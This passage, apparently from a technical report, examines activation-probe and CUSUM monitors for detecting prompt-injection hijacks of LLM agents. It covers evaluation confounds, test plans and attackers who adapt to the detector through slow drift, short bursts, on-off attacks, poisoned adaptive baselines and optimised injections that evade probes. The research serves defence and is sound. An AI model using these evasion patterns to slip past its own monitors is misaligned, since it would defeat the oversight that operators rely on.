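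An operator can apply two thresholds to one CUSUM total. In the example, a total of 9.7 could trigger a check and a total of 13.8 could trigger a block, so the check would start about eight readings before the block. If the check clears the session, the detector has to reset the total to zero, or the next token will probably trigger another check. The calibration runs should include these resets, because a long session with resets can trigger several checks, and the operator has to plan for all of them.

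## Checking that the detector responds to the hijack and not to something else

A threshold chosen from harmless sessions controls how often the detector raises false alarms on similar sessions, but it doesn't show what the score measures. A probe learns whatever separates the two groups of training examples, and hijacked examples usually differ from harmless ones in more than the hijack. They may come later in the task, follow longer text, have unusual formatting or concern another topic. A probe that relies on one of these confounds can score near 1.0 without detecting hijacks, and held-out examples with the same confound won't expose the problem.

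Change detectors are especially vulnerable to confounds, because a new topic or a switch to another language is also a change in the stream. As in the earlier example of a long table of prices, even a modest, harmless rise in the scores can multiply CUSUM's false alarms, because CUSUM adds the shift again at every reading while the confound lasts. A classifier that makes a single decision is affected only once. Position in the session is a confound throughout the session. If scores rise gradually as a session gets longer, they eventually exceed the slack, and every session that runs long enough sets off an alarm.

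If most of the harmless training examples come from before an attack, the probe partly learns to separate late readings from early ones. Its baseline then describes the start of a task more than it describes harmless work.

### Position, length and formatting in agent runs

Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, measured how well a detector can perform on AgentDojo using only such confounds. They labelled readings by exposure, as Dong and colleagues had done, and took the negatives from the other readings in attacked runs. They then fitted a logistic regression to seven numbers, none of which comes from the model. Four describe the position in the conversation, such as the step number, and three measure the lengths of the prompt and the tool outputs.

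These seven numbers gave an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 across six open-weight models in applications that also appeared in training, and 0.91 to 0.96 in new applications. Probes on activations scored 0.97 to 1.00 on the same test, so a score in that range can't establish that a probe has detected the planted text.

Kale and Vishwanath next compared each attack with harmless cases at the same point in the same task. In one banking task, the agent opens a file containing a bill. The attack adds a block of text to that file, signed with the user's name, ordering a transfer to the attacker's account. The clean twin is the same bill without the block. The look-alike keeps the block and the signature, but the message only says that a planning review has moved to Friday. For each kind of case, the table gives the share that the probes flagged at the default probability threshold of 0.5, as a median over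 the six models.

| What the agent has just read | Should it be flagged? | Usual training, familiar applications | Matched training, familiar applications | Usual training, new applications | Matched training, new applications |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The attacker's order as plain text | Yes | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |
| Clean twin | No | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Look-alike | No | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
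| Harmless instruction to a person | No | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |

The usual probe responds partly to the injection. It ranked attacks above their clean twins with an AUROC of 0.87 in familiar applications and 0.90 in new ones. But at this threshold it also flagged four in five clean twins, so reaching that point in the task was usually enough to trigger an alarm, even without an injection.

For the matched training, Kale and Vishwanath added look-alikes and readings from clean runs, including the twins, as negatives. They also added plain-text orders as positives so that formatting alone wouldn't predict the label. The AUROC against clean twins rose to 0.98 in familiar applications, but only to 0.92 in new ones. Part of the improvement came from a different fitting method, which flagged 59% of the twins after training on the usual data.

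Adding negative examples one kind at a time showed that the detector needs both clean twins and look-alikes. Clean twins cut false alarms on twins from 57% to 22%, while the same number of clean readings from other points in the task cut them only to 45%. Look-alikes cut false alarms on look-alikes from 96% to 12%, but the detector still flagged 37% of the twins.

The repair carries over only partly to formats that were not among the training negatives. When harmless notices followed a "TODO:" or a fake system marker, the matched probe still flagged 49% of them in familiar applications. It also flagged a third of the harmless instructions to people, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. No probe in the study was trained on such instructions. They are common in email, so the training negatives for an email assistant's probe should include them.

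A strict threshold hides most of these faults. Kale and Vishwanath also set each threshold to flag 1% of normal tool outputs from the test application. In new applications, the usual probe then caught a median of 87% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, compared with 74% for the matched probe. Most clean twins scored below the threshold. A strict threshold therefore helps a detector that judges each reading separately, but it may not help CUSUM, which adds up scores far too low to raise an alarm on their own, so a small, persistent effect of position could still accumulate.

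### A banner full of gibberish

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, used tighter controls on one screenshot-based web agent. They replayed 80 recorded web tasks through Qwen2.5-VL-7B and drew a banner with a malicious instruction on one screenshot in each task. On 20 test tasks, a probe separated attacked from clean screenshots with an AUROC of 0.998. They then changed the banner's content but kept its position, font and colour, and scored the new screenshots with the same probe.

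| Banner content | AUROC against clean screenshots | AUROC of the malicious banner against this one |
|---|---:|---:|
| Malicious instruction | 0.998 | – |
| Scrambled characters | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| Coloured box without text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

The probe did not distinguish the attack from gibberish, so its near-perfect score came largely from responding to the presence of text in a banner. It may also have responded somewhat to meaning, because the malicious banner scored higher than the harmless instruction in 18 of the 20 pairs. The size of that effect is uncertain because the test used 20 tasks and only five different harmless instructions.

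For instructions planted in the text of a page or a tool result, a baseline of four numbers scored 1.000, compared with the probe's 0.705 and 0.771. One of the four was the increase in prompt length over the clean version of the same step, which is zero for every clean example by construction. The perfect score therefore reflects a flaw in the test, and the baseline isn't a usable detector. When Li and colleagues compared the attacks with harmless insertions of about the same length, the probe scored the harmless text higher in 70% to 85% of the tasks.

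Inserting any text moves the activations away from their earlier state, so almost any score based on activation deltas will appear to detect a hijack when planted text is compared with no text. A more useful test compares planted text with harmless text of the same length.

### Planted text that the model ignores

Even a probe that responds only to planted orders may fail to detect hijacks. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) tested five methods that use a model's internal state. They ran 2,000 attacks on each of two models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B. The attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts all used the same template. The overall AUROC ranged from 0.68 to 0.94. They then split the attacks by whether the model followed them in its answer.

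PIShield, which probes activations at the end of the text, detected failed attacks better than successful ones. Its AUROC on Qwen was 0.898 for failed attacks and 0.637 for successful ones, and on Gemma it was 0.980 and 0.821. A plausible explanation is that blatant attacks are easy both for a probe to detect and for the model to refuse. Attention Tracker, which measures how far certain attention heads shift from the user's task to the outside text, detected successful attacks better. Its AUROC was 0.949 for successful attacks and 0.691 for failed ones on Qwen, and 0.887 and 0.636 on Gemma.

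Wording could explain part of the difference. To get more successes, Gupta and Tembey replaced some failed attacks with successful versions that had an added sentence telling the model to treat the planted instruction as the controlling request. These versions make up 234 of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma but only 53 of the 800 on Qwen, so the Qwen results are better evidence about obedience.

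Gupta and Tembey also cite BASIS, a 2026 study by Qin and colleagues that trained one probe to detect the presence of an injection and another to predict whether the attack would succeed. The first probe detected injections perfectly, but its AUROC for predicting which attacks would succeed was only 0.707. The second, trained on success labels, reached 0.953. Training a probe to detect adoption therefore requires examples in which the model obeyed an injected order and others in which it read one and ignored it.

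Ordinary mistakes are a poor substitute for those examples. Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, trained probes to predict wrong tool calls in harmless AgentDojo runs and then tested them on harmless and attacked runs. The probes' AUROC ranged from 0.43 to 0.73 across three models. The entropy of the tool-call tokens did better in all twelve combinations of model and condition, though most of the differences were within statistical noise. On Qwen2.5-14B, the probe's AUROC was about the same under prompt injection as on harmless runs (0.70), but it fell to 0.431, which is below chance, under an attack that tried to override the system's instructions.

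### Unfamiliar sources and ordinary typos

Test examples from the same collections as the training examples share their topics and formatting. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) therefore trained a probe on all but one collection, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each of 18 collections of attacks and harmless text, which contained 105,000 prompts in total. On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC fell from 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation to 0.912. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

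The losses varied by dataset and model. The Llama probe flagged 0.8% of other Enron emails when its training data included Enron's office emails, but 17.4% when it didn't, a false-positive rate that would make it useless for an email assistant. The same probe caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a held-out collection of instructions planted in tool results, while the corresponding probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

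Many of the collections are entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a classifier that recognises the collection can infer the label. A classifier could identify a prompt's collection from raw activations 89% of the time. But this shortcut can't account for the whole drop, because the gap was still 12.5 points on five collections that mix the two classes. Fomin also tried seven standard remedies, such as reweighting the examples, and the best gained 0.7 points.

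The held-out probe still caught 53.1% of indirect injections while flagging 3.7% of harmless prompts, compared with 27.4% and 3.0% for LlamaGuard, a text classifier. A classification suffix can improve transfer for some models. David and Fomin found that it raised the AUROC on unseen sources from 0.74 to 0.93 on Gemma-4-12B, but the AUROC on two other models was already 0.93 or higher without it.

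Small harmless changes to the input can also make a detector miss attacks. In *Latent Undertow*, typos lowered a probe's recall by 12 points but its AUROC only from 0.998 to 0.9925, so a builder who checked only the AUROC would have missed the problem. A larger classifier at the same token lost just as much recall, which suggests that the cause is the token position where the activations are read.

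Probes that combined activations from the entire message lost at most 0.5 points to typos, compared with 3.7 points for a single-token probe retrained on messages with typos. Once every second word had a typo, the loss depended on how the probe combined positions. Attention and maximum-based pooling lost about 4 points, while a network that averaged all positions equally lost 17.

A harmless typo turns the activation at its token by more than 35 degrees, which is the average angle between the final activations of two unrelated prompts. If a detector scores every token by distance, its score would probably jump at each typo and stay raised for about ten tokens, so the effects of nearby typos would overlap. A badly typed email could then push CUSUM over its threshold even if it contained no planted instruction.

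### What the audit of tool-call detectors adds

Many hijack detectors read the log of an agent's tool calls instead of its activations. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations of detectors for compromised or abnormal agents. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test examples, depending on the evaluation. No evaluation varied its own share, and six had no test on a second benchmark or source. Abbasi and colleagues then built their own detectors to measure what such evaluations miss.

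A logistic regression on tool names and behaviour had an AUROC of 0.879. Its threshold was fixed in advance to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data. If 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision would be 0.076, or about twelve false alarms for each hijack caught. Precision was 0.117 against ordinary harmless sessions, but 0.039 against harmless sessions designed to resemble attacks.

Unfamiliar tools reversed the ranking of the detectors. When all the tools were familiar, a recurrent network outperformed the logistic regression, with an AUROC of 0.936. When Abbasi and colleagues hid every tool name, the network's AUROC fell to 0.674, below that of a simple model that never used tool names (0.830), and its false-positive rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. The network had an input for unknown tools, but no training example had used it. Randomly hiding tool names during training kept the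 false-positive rate at or below 7% and raised the AUROC without tool names to 0.794.

Five detectors trained on the AgentDrift benchmark did no better than guessing on AgentDojo, scoring between 0.47 and 0.52. The same designs scored 0.741 to 0.996 when trained on AgentDojo. One of the five was a reconstruction of DriftNet's architecture, which scored 0.998 on AgentDrift and 0.481 on AgentDojo. This result is a reason to doubt that DriftNet's near-perfect figures would hold on other benchmarks, although the reconstruction is not the published detector.

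In both benchmarks, the text alone helps distinguish attacked runs from harmless ones. Five fixed attack phrases occur in 99.6% of the hijacked AgentDojo logs and in none of the harmless ones. In AgentDrift's training data, the token "2026" appears in 74% of harmless runs but in fewer than 5% of attacked ones. A language model with no training on either benchmark scored 0.930 on AgentDojo by judging whether each action served the user's request. With an open-weight model and the standard decision rule, however, this method's precision would be only 0.096 at a 2% attack rate.

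Some of these lessons apply directly to detectors that use activations. The rarity of attacks and the mix of harmless sessions affect these detectors as they affect any other. They can also pick up textual giveaways, because activations encode the text that the model has read. In Kale and Vishwanath's study, a simple word-count classifier separated AgentDojo attacks from their clean counterparts about as well as the activation probes did, or better.

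Failure on unfamiliar tools should be tested separately. An activation probe doesn't receive an empty input for an unknown tool, because the language model processes the tool's name as text. The probe's ranking may therefore degrade less than the recurrent network's, but its threshold may still fail. Kale and Vishwanath set thresholds to flag 1% of normal tool outputs in the training applications. In new applications, those thresholds flagged 1% to 7% of normal outputs with matched training and 2% to 11% with the usual training, depending on the model.

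A detector also needs a separate test of whether its performance falls to chance on new data, though the activation results so far are above chance. Gupta and Tembey trained an exposure probe on AgentDojo and applied it to their own prompts, where its AUROC was 0.836 on Qwen and 0.683 on Gemma. These scores are well below those of similar probes tested on AgentDojo. The format, the attacks and the harmless text all changed at once, so we can't tell from this comparison which of them caused the drop.

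### What a high AUROC does show

A high AUROC shows that some property of the activations separates the attacked and harmless examples in that data set, but that property may not be the hijack. An AUROC of 0.95 is strong evidence that the detector responds to the hijack if position, length and word counts give only 0.60 on the same examples, and weak evidence if they also give 0.95.

By that standard, the exposure results of Dong and colleagues still hold, but they are weaker. Kale and Vishwanath's controls suggest that position and length contribute to the results, but the same kind of probe still ranked attacks well above their clean counterparts. With thresholds meant to flag 1% of normal tool outputs, it also caught a median of 79% to 87% of the successful attacks. Position is less of a confound for TaskTracker, which compares clean and poisoned text within one fixed template. For adoption,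 the most relevant published comparison is by Fayyazi and colleagues, who separated agents that followed an injection from agents that had only read one.

### A test plan

The tests below are ordered from easiest to most demanding. Failing one makes the results of later tests hard to interpret, so a builder should fix the problem before moving on.

1. **Build a detector without the model.** Train one simple classifier on position and lengths and another on word counts, using the same examples as the probe. The test fails if either comes close to the probe's AUROC. The data then can't show that the activations add anything, and the builder needs better-matched examples.

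2. **Insert matched harmless changes.** Stop a recorded task at a tool output and continue it in several versions. One contains a planted order and one contains nothing extra. Others contain harmless text of the same length, such as a new topic, a table, a passage with typos, a request to a colleague, a notice in the attack's formatting, or a security newsletter that quotes an attack. All versions have identical readings up to the insertion, so any later difference in the CUSUM total comes from the inserted text and its effects. The test fails if the total climbs after a harmless version about as fast as after the planted order. If it climbs even with nothing inserted, the score is probably following position. If it climbs only for the newsletter, the probe detects the wording of instructions without regard to their role. The builder can add the failed cases to the training negatives, but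 should keep some kinds of change out of training for the next test.

3. **Compare orders that the model obeys with orders that it ignores.** Where possible, run the same planted text several times and use the cases in which the model sometimes obeys, so that wording can't explain the result. Similar scores for both outcomes mean that the detector measures exposure. That may be acceptable for an alarm that only adds a warning, but not for one that blocks the agent. Higher scores for ignored orders are worse, because raising the threshold would then remove the real hijacks first.

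4. **Hold out whole sources.** Leave out an entire application with its tools, an attack family and a source of harmless email, first separately and then together. Report each result, since a good average can conceal a source on which the detector catches nothing. The AUROC can also stay high while every score in a new application shifts upward. The builder should therefore check whether the mean harmless score is still below the slack, because CUSUM will otherwise raise false alarms throughout that application.

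5. **Freeze the detector and test it at realistic attack rates.** Fix the layer, slack and threshold without using the test data, then run the detector on fresh sessions from the real service and on a separate set of hijacked sessions. Calculate precision for several plausible attack rates, such as 0.1% and 1%, and report false alarms separately for each kind of harmless task. Count a hijack as caught only if the alarm comes before the harmful call. A failure may appear as a high AUROC with mostly false alarms, or as an acceptable overall rate that hides an alarm in nearly every session of one kind, such as translation. If the detector meets its target only after someone adjusts the threshold on these sessions, it has failed, and the next attempt needs new sessions.

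## Attackers who adapt to the detector

All the attacks in such a test plan exist before the detector does. A real attacker can rewrite the planted text after learning how the detector works, or after earlier attempts fail. Rahman and Alouani (2026) showed in *Bypassing Prompt Injection Detectors through Evasive Injections* that optimised inputs evaded activation-based injection detectors, including several probes at once.

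The proofs that CUSUM is optimal assume that the distribution after the change, f₁, is fixed and known, so they don't cover an attacker who chooses f₁. The operator can tune CUSUM to one possible change, but the attacker can cause a different one.

### A change that shrinks as the detector gets stricter

Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, study an attacker who knows the required ARL0 (γ) and chooses f₁ accordingly. They prove that if the attacker makes the change smaller as γ rises, so that γD stays roughly constant, the shortest possible detection delay grows in proportion to γ instead of log γ.

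For normally distributed scores, D is μ²/2, so the shift μ has to shrink in proportion to 1/√γ. With an ARL0 of 10,000 and a shift of 0.01 standard deviations, their formula gives a delay of about 5,600 readings, even for a CUSUM designed for that shift. For a shift of one standard deviation, the delay is about 15 readings.

An attack that small may do very little damage per reading, so Ramtin and colleagues also calculate the total damage before the alarm. If the damage per reading is proportional to the shift, the most total damage an attacker can do grows like √γ, so making false alarms a hundred times rarer would let the attacker do ten times as much damage.

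Nobody knows how small a shift in activations a real injection can cause. A model that pursues an attacker's goal presumably has to represent that goal somewhere, which may set a minimum size for the shift. But a probe reads only some directions in the activations, and the minimum shift along those directions may be much smaller.

### Slow attacks and short attacks

An attacker could exploit two limits of the earlier CUSUM, which has a slack of 0.5 and a threshold of 4. Harmless scores again follow N(0, 1), and the average run length before a false alarm (ARL0) is 338 readings.

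Suppose an attack raises the mean score by 0.4 for as long as it lasts. Each reading adds 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 on average, so the total tends to fall back towards zero. An alarm then depends on chance and, by Siegmund's approximation, comes after about 39 readings on average. Raising the threshold to 9.7, which gives an ARL0 of 100,000, helps this attacker by increasing the average delay to about 277 readings.

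An attack that raises the mean by 1.0 but lasts only five readings adds about 2.5 to the CUSUM total on average, so it usually ends before the alarm. Because of noise, the total still has at least a 25% chance of reaching a threshold of 4 in that time, but well under a 1% chance of reaching 9.7.

An attacker can also repeat short bursts. *Real-Time Detection of Hybrid and Stealthy Cyber-Attacks in Smart Grid* (2018) describes on-off attacks that pause to keep CUSUM's total below the threshold. In the example, the total takes about five harmless readings to fall by the 2.5 that a burst added. An attacker who is active in 40% of readings produces an average step of −0.1, the same as the slow attack.

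Both constraints limit the attacker. The slow attacker has to keep the probe's score within half a standard deviation of normal throughout, for both the planted text and the model's response to it. That may rule out blunt orders or make the model less likely to obey the planted text.

The short attacker has to finish within five readings. If the detector reads every token, five readings cover a few words, which is too short for a tool call that names an address and several files. If the detector reads once per action, the limit barely constrains the attacker, because most hijacks need only one action.

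Changing how the detector adds up scores won't solve the problem of short attacks. Five readings at 0.5 nats each multiply the odds of a hijack by about 12. If one session in a thousand is hijacked, those readings raise the odds to only about 1 in 80.

### Bounding the harm that causes no alarm

Engineers who protect water plants and power grids have studied a similar attacker. In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) assume an attacker who has taken over a sensor or a pump and knows the plant model, the statistical test and the threshold. This attacker stays below whatever threshold the operator sets, so the detection rate is always zero and a curve of detection against false positives is useless. Urbina and colleagues instead plot the most harm the attacker can do per unit of time without raising an alarm against the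 average time between false alarms.

They find that a limit on single readings lets the attacker falsify every reading by the full limit. Against CUSUM, the attacker can use up the threshold once and then add only the slack at each reading. In the normal example, an attacker who could set the scores exactly could accumulate a deviation of nearly 4 + 0.5n over n readings without triggering a CUSUM alarm. Shewhart's chart with a limit of 2.75, which has almost the same ARL0, would allow 2.75n. Over 20 readings, that is 14 for CUSUM and 55 for Shewhart's chart, so CUSUM restrains long attacks better. It is worse at restraining immediate attacks, because it allows a deviation of 4.5 in a single reading, compared with 2.75 for Shewhart's chart.

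CUSUM's advantage over tests on single readings during long attacks appeared in a working water-treatment testbed. The attacker falsified a level sensor to make a tank overflow, which took a deviation of 0.3 metres. A test on single readings could prevent the overflow only with many false alarms, while CUSUM prevented it with a false alarm about every 170 minutes. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) derives a similar advantage mathematically. At false-alarm rates from 1% to 10%, a chi-squared test allowed an error at least twice as large as CUSUM did.

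Urbina and colleagues also show that testing a detector only on ordinary attacks can be misleading. In another part of the testbed, CUSUM with a simple model of the water's acidity caught every attack they first tried. But an attacker who adapted to a more elaborate linear model could still drive the pH below 5, acidic enough to damage the equipment, in less than three minutes. The best nonlinear model of normal behaviour delayed this to more than five minutes but did not prevent it.

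CUSUM's accumulation rule limits an attacker in the same way whether the score comes from a water tank or from a probe on a language model. To stay below the threshold for long, the attacker has to keep the average score near the slack. In both cases, a more precise baseline also reduces how far the attacker can deviate without being detected.

The comparison with physical plants fails when it comes to harm. A tank that is 10 centimetres too full is less dangerous than one that is 30 centimetres too full, whereas Urbina and colleagues note that attacks on information systems mostly either succeed or fail. A confidential file sent to an outsider can't be recovered, even if the detector's score barely moved. No physical law ties the size of the score to the size of the harm, so limiting the score doesn't limit the harm. A secret leaked a few characters at a time is closer to the water tank.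 Even in a plant, the bounds in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors* exist only if errors die away by themselves, and the effects of a sent email don't.

An attacker who plants text in an email also has less control than one who has taken over a sensor and can choose its exact reading. The email attacker chooses only the words, and the model turns them into activations. Planting text is more like attacking a pump, which Urbina and colleagues found harder to hide because the attacker can't predict exactly how the plant will respond. The defender's advantage shrinks if the assistant runs on an open-weight model, since the attacker can run a copy and compute the activations.

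### Baselines that absorb the attack

An operator might let the baseline update itself so that new kinds of harmless work don't keep causing alarms. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) tested this approach with one hostile source of data. They simulated five agents that questioned each other about 50 facts, ten of which changed over time. The monitor reduced all the agents' answers at each step to one number and raised an alarm when that number left its usual range.

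The monitor raised repeated alarms as the agents learned new facts when its limits were fixed from an early period. Recalculating the limits from the latest 200 steps removed most of those alarms. Helm and colleagues then had one agent start giving a planted answer, with a probability that rose to 75%. The monitor with recalculated limits raised several alarms in a row when the rise took 10 steps. When the rise took 800 steps, the limits shifted with the attack and its readings mostly stayed inside them, while the other agents' accuracy declined.

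Suppose a hijack detector's baseline is the mean of the last 200 scores, and an attacker raises the true mean by 0.004 standard deviations per reading. The baseline lags by about 100 readings, so the scores average only about 0.4 standard deviations above it. After 1,000 readings the true mean has risen by 4 standard deviations, but a CUSUM with a slack of 0.5 still doesn't tend to grow, because the slack is larger than the gap.

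CUSUM has the same problem even though it accumulates evidence over time, because the error is in the baseline it subtracts. Helm and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a slow enough attack can reach a limited target while the alarm rate stays arbitrarily close to normal. They conjecture that no monitor can accept all legitimate change and still detect all hostile drift.

An email assistant can avoid most of this dilemma by using a fixed baseline. Its sessions are short, and planted text can't alter a baseline taken when the user makes the request. The operator can also keep the Phase I settings frozen between recalibrations, but this leads to more false alarms when users' work changes, as in Helm and colleagues' fixed chart. A fixed baseline also protects only against text that comes after it. If the assistant carries notes from one session to the next, a planted instruction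 may already be in its context when the user makes the request. An attack during the reference period could also contaminate the frozen settings.

### An attacker who can read the monitor

*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) first considers an attacker who does nothing until a system passes its safety assessment. If the assessment ends at that point, no statistical test can rule out such an attacker, because the data are identical to those from a system without one. Systems therefore need monitoring during deployment even if they passed a test beforehand.

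Singh then replayed recorded AgentDojo banking streams through two monitors. Each monitor received one yes-or-no reading per task for whether the attacker's goal had been achieved. Both relied on the assumption that this happens in at most 5% of harmless tasks. One monitor was a likelihood-ratio test tuned to attacks that succeed half the time, and the other was a mixture test, which averaged the likelihood ratios for many possible success rates. Of 48 attacked streams of four tasks each, the tuned monitor stopped 31, after 2.68 tasks on average, and the mixture monitor stopped 25, after 2.36 tasks. Neither raised an alarm on 48 streams without an attack.

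Stopping more than half the streams with either monitor reduced the attacker's successes only from 2.00 to 1.56 per stream. One success multiplies the evidence by about ten, but an alarm needs a factor of twenty, so both monitors always let the first success through. The replay shows that accumulating evidence helps little when the stream is short and each reading is itself a completed harm. Monitors that read activations before the harmful call could in principle do better.

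Singh also ran a live test with 24 tasks per run, in which a language model decided when to attack. This attacker could see the monitor's exact rule and current total.

| Monitor | Runs stopped | Mean tasks before a stop | Tasks attacked | Successes per run |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0 of 48 | – | 99% | 12.00 |
| Tuned to one success rate | 38 of 48 | 14.8 | 58% | 4.71 |
| Mixture of rates | 45 of 48 | 11.4 | 68% | 3.81 |

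This is good evidence that a monitor can limit an attacker who knows everything about it, but part of the reduction came from ending runs early. With the mixture monitor, the assistant carried out 12.2 tasks per run instead of 24. The attacker's successes per completed task also fell, from 0.50 to about 0.31.

The tuned monitor has a weakness corresponding to CUSUM's slack. If the attacker succeeds in fewer than 21.8% of tasks, the evidence falls on average, and the expected harm can grow in proportion to the number of tasks. Singh proves that under the mixture monitor, successes above the assumed 5% rate grow only about as fast as the square root of the number of tasks, whatever the attacker does. The proof requires the monitor to reliably register every success and to shut the system down permanently at the first alarm.

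### Running several tests and probes

The operator can likewise run several CUSUMs, each with a different slack, and raise an alarm when any total passes its threshold. The table uses Siegmund's approximation, with every detector set to an overall ARL0 of about 100,000 readings. In the last row, each CUSUM has an ARL0 of 200,000, so that together they cause about as many false alarms as a single CUSUM with an ARL0 of 100,000.

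| Detector | Mean delay for a shift of 1.0 | Mean delay for a shift of 0.4 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Slack 0.5 | 20 readings | 277 readings |
| Slack 0.2 | 27 readings | 100 readings |
| Both | at most 21 readings | at most 109 readings |

Adding the second test delays detection of the stronger attack by about one reading, but detects the slow one well over 150 readings sooner. A Shewhart limit on the same scores can catch a hijack that causes a large shift in a single reading. At an ARL0 of 100,000, the limit is about 4.3 standard deviations, and it would have a 77% chance of catching a hijack that moves one reading by 5 standard deviations.

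A detector can also combine tests that look for different kinds of evidence. *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2020) adds a check on whether deviations look random. To stay undetected, an attacker who had been pushing a sensor steadily in one direction then had to push some readings the other way. Helm and colleagues similarly expect that running a Shewhart chart and a CUSUM together would leave fewer schedules that evade both, though they haven't tested this.

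Using several probes helps only if they fail on different inputs. Probes trained on the same examples at neighbouring layers probably fail on many of the same inputs, and Rahman and Alouani showed that a single input can fool several probes. More promising options are to train probes on different attacks, read activations at different positions, and add a monitor that reads text instead of activations. Rahman and Alouani found that retraining on varied attacks was highly effective against the attacks they had studied, but a new attack aimed at the retrained probes would be a harder test.

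If the detector adds its probes' scores, an attacker who can push one score far down may cancel the evidence from all the others. *Byzantine Fault Tolerant Distributed Quickest Change Detection* (2013) proves a version of this for sensor networks, where a single compromised sensor makes CUSUM's delay grow in proportion to the ARL0 rather than to its logarithm. Limiting how far any one probe can lower the total, or letting each probe raise its own alarm, avoids this problem but requires a stricter threshold for each probe.

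### Noticing repeated attempts

An attacker who doesn't know the detector's weak points usually has to try many times, and those attempts leave evidence in other sessions. Suppose each attempt raises a session's score by 0.4 standard deviations, too little to detect in a single session. The average of 100 such sessions is 4 standard errors above normal, which is easy to detect. But if the same 100 attempts are mixed into 10,000 sessions, the overall average rises by only 0.4 standard errors. The detector therefore has to group sessions that may share an attacker, for example by sender, destination address or similar wording.

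*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor of this kind for catching people who misuse agents through many accounts. It gives each request a suspicion score, groups similar requests from different users, and sends a group to a language model for review when the sum of its highest scores passes a threshold. It caught distributed attacks about 30% earlier than a monitor that judged each conversation separately, with negligible extra delay for about 99% of traffic. The advantage narrowed as harmless traffic grew, consistent with the calculation above. Brown and colleagues also gave a team of attackers full access to the monitor for two months. After improvements, it also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the attackers reused variants of their prompts across accounts.

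A two-sample test doesn't require defining in advance what counts as suspicious. It compares a batch of recent inputs with a reference batch to test whether both could have come from the same distribution. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* applies one to a model's hidden states, using only an attack-free reference. It detected jailbreaks in a public collection significantly better than standard two-sample tests did. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) reports that a similar test was effective against people who copy a model by sending it many harmless-looking queries. The test worked in all fourteen pairings of attack and normal traffic, including traffic that mixed several users.

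These results concern misuse, jailbreaks and copying, so applying them to planted emails is still an extrapolation. Tests across sessions also detect attacks too late to protect the first victims, though the operator can block the sender or retrain the probe before the next ones. They also miss attackers who have a copy of both the model and the probe, since these attackers can rehearse offline and send a single email.

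### What a robustness claim must report

Published evaluations, such as the replay by Alfano and colleagues, seldom let the attacker adapt to the detector. Anyone who claims that a detector is robust should therefore first state what the attacker knew: the model, the probe's weights, the threshold, or only whether an attempt had worked. They should also report how many attempts and how much computing time the attacker had, and whether the attacker targeted the final detector, including its accumulation rule, or only the probe.

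Evaluations should mainly report the harm done before an alarm, at a stated number of false alarms per harmless session. An attack counts only if it evades the detector and still hijacks the model, since text that avoids the alarm by becoming harmless is a success for the defender. For an attack on a mailbox, the harm might be the share of attempts that send a file, and for a slow leak, the number of characters revealed. Measuring this harm at several thresholds, with the attacker adapting separately to each, gives the kind of curve that Urbina and colleagues drew for water plants.

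Evaluators should report results separately for slow, short and repeated attacks, because an average over all three can hide one that always works. They should also report which data can change the baseline and how much ordinary work the assistant still completes with the detector running. If the operator changes the detector in response to the results, the attacker must get another chance to adapt before anyone repeats the claim that the detector withstands attack.

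## Raising the alarm before the harmful action

Measuring the harm done before an alarm requires a deadline. For an agent, the deadline is when the software runs the harmful tool call, and a good score after that doesn't count.

It is easier to raise the alarm before harm occurs with an agent than with a chatbot. A chatbot's user can read harmful text while the model is still writing it, but an agent's tool call does nothing until the software runs it. The operator controls that software and can delay the call.

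### A timeline for the email assistant

Suppose a session with the email assistant contains the following tokens (the counts are invented).

| Tokens | Content |
|---|---|
| 1–400 | Developer's instructions and user's request |
| 401–700 | Harmless part of the email |
| 701–740 | Planted order to forward the contract files |
| 741–800 | Rest of the email |
| 801–840 | Reasoning about the summary |
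| 841–920 | Reasoning about forwarding the files |
| 921–980 | Tool call that sends the files |

The software runs the call after token 980. A detector that responds to the planted text therefore has 280 readings to raise the alarm. One that responds to adoption has 140, and one that responds only to the call has 60.

Reading the email takes almost none of the available time because a model processes incoming text in large chunks, much faster than it writes. A probe can therefore score the whole email before the model has written a word. The model spends most of the time before the deadline writing 180 tokens, which takes 3.6 seconds at 50 tokens per second.

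The next table applies delays from the earlier examples to a hijack that begins at token 841.

| Detector | Alarm at about token | In time? |
|---|---:|---|
| CUSUM on every token, shift of 1.0, ARL0 of 100,000 | 860 | Yes, with 120 tokens left |
| The same, with an ARL0 of 6.2 million | 868 | Yes, with 112 tokens left |
| CUSUM on 50-token averages, needing two full blocks | 950 | Yes, with 30 tokens left |
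| CUSUM on every token, shift of 0.4, ARL0 of 100,000 | 1,117 | No, 137 tokens late |
| One reading per action, needing 20 readings | None before the call | No |

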